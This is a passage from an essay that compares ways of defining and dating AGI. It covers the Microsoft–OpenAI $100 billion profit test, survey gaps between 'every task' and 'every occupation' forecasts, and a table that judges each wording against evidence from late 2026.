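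Zvi thinks effects that AI has yet to have should count towards its level. He wrote that AI would reach level 8 even without major improvements, because people would eventually make full use of existing models. He accepted that AI had not yet had as much impact as level 7 technologies, so someone who counted only realised effects could accept all his facts and still put AI at level 6. When Zvi asked his Twitter followers whether models one generation better would be at least as important as the internet, only 45% agreed.

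### A hundred billion dollars

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in a contract on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems capable of generating the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The companies needed a test because Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was due to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

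A profit is easier to check than "every task", but this threshold was based on what investors were owed and doesn't measure how capable AI is or how much society has changed. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertising to a billion people who used its chatbot for recipes, while the developer of a much better system might earn very little if competitors sold equally good ones.

OpenAI could also manipulate the test, because it can choose when to make a profit. It could postpone profits for years by spending its income on data centres, or bring them forward by cutting research. And if systems only have to be *capable* of generating the money, somebody has to estimate profits that don't exist yet, and OpenAI would gain from a high estimate while Microsoft would gain from a low one.

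In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, so less depended on the panel's decision. The panel makes it harder for either company to decide the matter in its own favour, but the result depends on which experts sit on it and what they mean by AGI.

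### Comparing the faults

None of these wordings avoids all five faults, and fixing one often makes another worse. Replacing a profit figure with a panel removes an arbitrary number but makes the answer depend on the panel's judgment. Raising a growth threshold makes it more likely that AI caused any growth that meets it, but the question takes longer to settle.

| Wording | Threshold | Could something else cause it? | When the answer comes | Room for gaming | Who decides |
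|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Every task or occupation | No, it tests machines | After the last task falls | Little | Nobody in particular |
| Metaculus | Scores on chosen exams | No | When someone announces it | Training for the exams | Developers, or three judges |
| Replacing half of work | 50% | Yes, jobs disappear for many reasons | Long after AI has the ability | Choosing how to divide tasks | Whoever lists the tasks |
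| Growth | Any fixed rate | Yes, unless the rate is very high | After the figures are published | Little | Statistical agencies |
| Panel on AGI | 90th percentile, 90% of tasks, five times the cost | No | When a majority agrees | Voting for one's own forecast | The panellists of the day |
| Richter scale | Famous inventions | Yes | 2040 | Picking favourable comparisons | Anyone who rates AI |
| Profit | $100 billion | Yes, such as advertising | When profits arrive, or someone predicts them | Timing of spending | The two companies |

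The questions about capability look best on attribution only because they don't require a change in the world, so nobody has to do the hardest part, which is showing that AI caused one.

### How far the wording moves the date

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest AI Impacts survey, gives dates for the two questions about all human work. Researchers answered in December 2024, although AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The dates below are those by which the forecasters collectively gave a 50% chance:

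| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task: 2042 | Every occupation is automatable: 2098 | 56 years |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI can do 50% of paid tasks: 2028 | AI can do 99% of them: 2068 | 40 years |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Many systems together can do 90%: 2043 | One system can do 90%: about 2050 | 7.5 years |
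| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: August 2028 | "General" AI: October 2032 | About 4 years |

The largest gap, between the dates for tasks and occupations, is also the strangest. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and the questions contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate puzzles for AI to solve, while "every occupation" makes them picture a particular surgeon or teacher. The gap lets people quote either an alarming date (2042, for tasks) or a reassuring one (2098, for occupations) from the same survey.

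The median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, and it moved 19 years closer over the next eight years, which included the release of ChatGPT. Changing the question moves the date almost three times as far as those eight years of AI progress did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a similar gap in the 2016 survey, where the two questions gave 45 and 120 years, so the gap is not an accident of one survey.

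The gaps in their own survey are easier to explain, because doing 99% of tasks is harder than doing 50%. But their respondents were not fully consistent either. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 40% of tasks in five years and 60% in ten, which suggests passing 50% after about seven and a half years. When respondents were asked directly when AI would be able to do 50%, their median answer was ten years. The mean was about 22 years, because a few people gave very late dates, so answers to the same question could be reported as 2028 or 2040, depending on whether the median or the mean was used.

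A forecast's date can also depend on the conditions attached to it. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. Their median probability for that assumption was 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Their median date for a 75% conditional chance, or 60% overall, was 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different people's answers, but ignoring the condition makes AGI seem about seven years closer.

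Forecasts can differ because of who is asked as well as how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, 12 years earlier than the AI Impacts figure. Its definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and cost, but the forecasters were also different people, with what the project calls fairly aggressive timelines. Researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, where only 10% of the people invited replied. To know how much each cause contributed to the 12-year gap, someone would have to ask both groups the same question.

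### The wordings applied to AI in late 2026

Several of the questions have two possible answers, depending on whether AI must have had the effect or only be able to have it. The panel's question is easier to answer. If most experts already thought AGI existed, their median date would not have been 2050. The survey predates the newest models, but in October 2026 only 22.3% of 103 AI researchers told the news site Cybernews that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). They used a looser definition than the panel's.

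"Undecidable" in the table means that the evidence available in late 2026 can't settle the matter.

| Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | Not met | The best AI still failed 84% of one set of freelance projects |
| Every occupation is automatable (AI Impacts) | Not met | The same failures include work that people do for a living |
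| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | Undecidable | AI may have the abilities, but the question was still open in July |
| "General" AI (Metaculus) | Not met | The question was still open, and forecasters expected an answer in 2032 |
| AI assists with 18% of American work hours (experts' forecast for 2030) | Not met | The figure was 5.3% in August |
| AI has replaced people in half of useful work (Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definition) | Not met | About 3% of employed Americans said they had lost a job to AI |
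| AI could feasibly do half of paid tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues' question) | Undecidable | Results vary too much between tests of paid work |
| American productivity grows by over 1.8% a year in the 2020s (Brynjolfsson and Gordon) | Undecidable | The period ends in 2029 |
| World growth reaches 30% a year | Not met | Growth is still close to its usual rate |
| World growth *would* be ten times as fast if everyone used AI where it paid (Cotra) | Undecidable | Nobody can observe full adoption |
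| Most panellists agree that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute) | Not met | The median expert expected this in 2050 |
| Level 8 on the Richter scale | Undecidable | It depends on whether future effects of existing AI count |
| Level 9 on the Richter scale | Not met | AI has not changed life as much as farming did |
| OpenAI has earned $100 billion in profit | Not met | It has not earned that much |
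| OpenAI's systems *could* earn $100 billion in profit | Undecidable | The answer depends on a forecast of its business |
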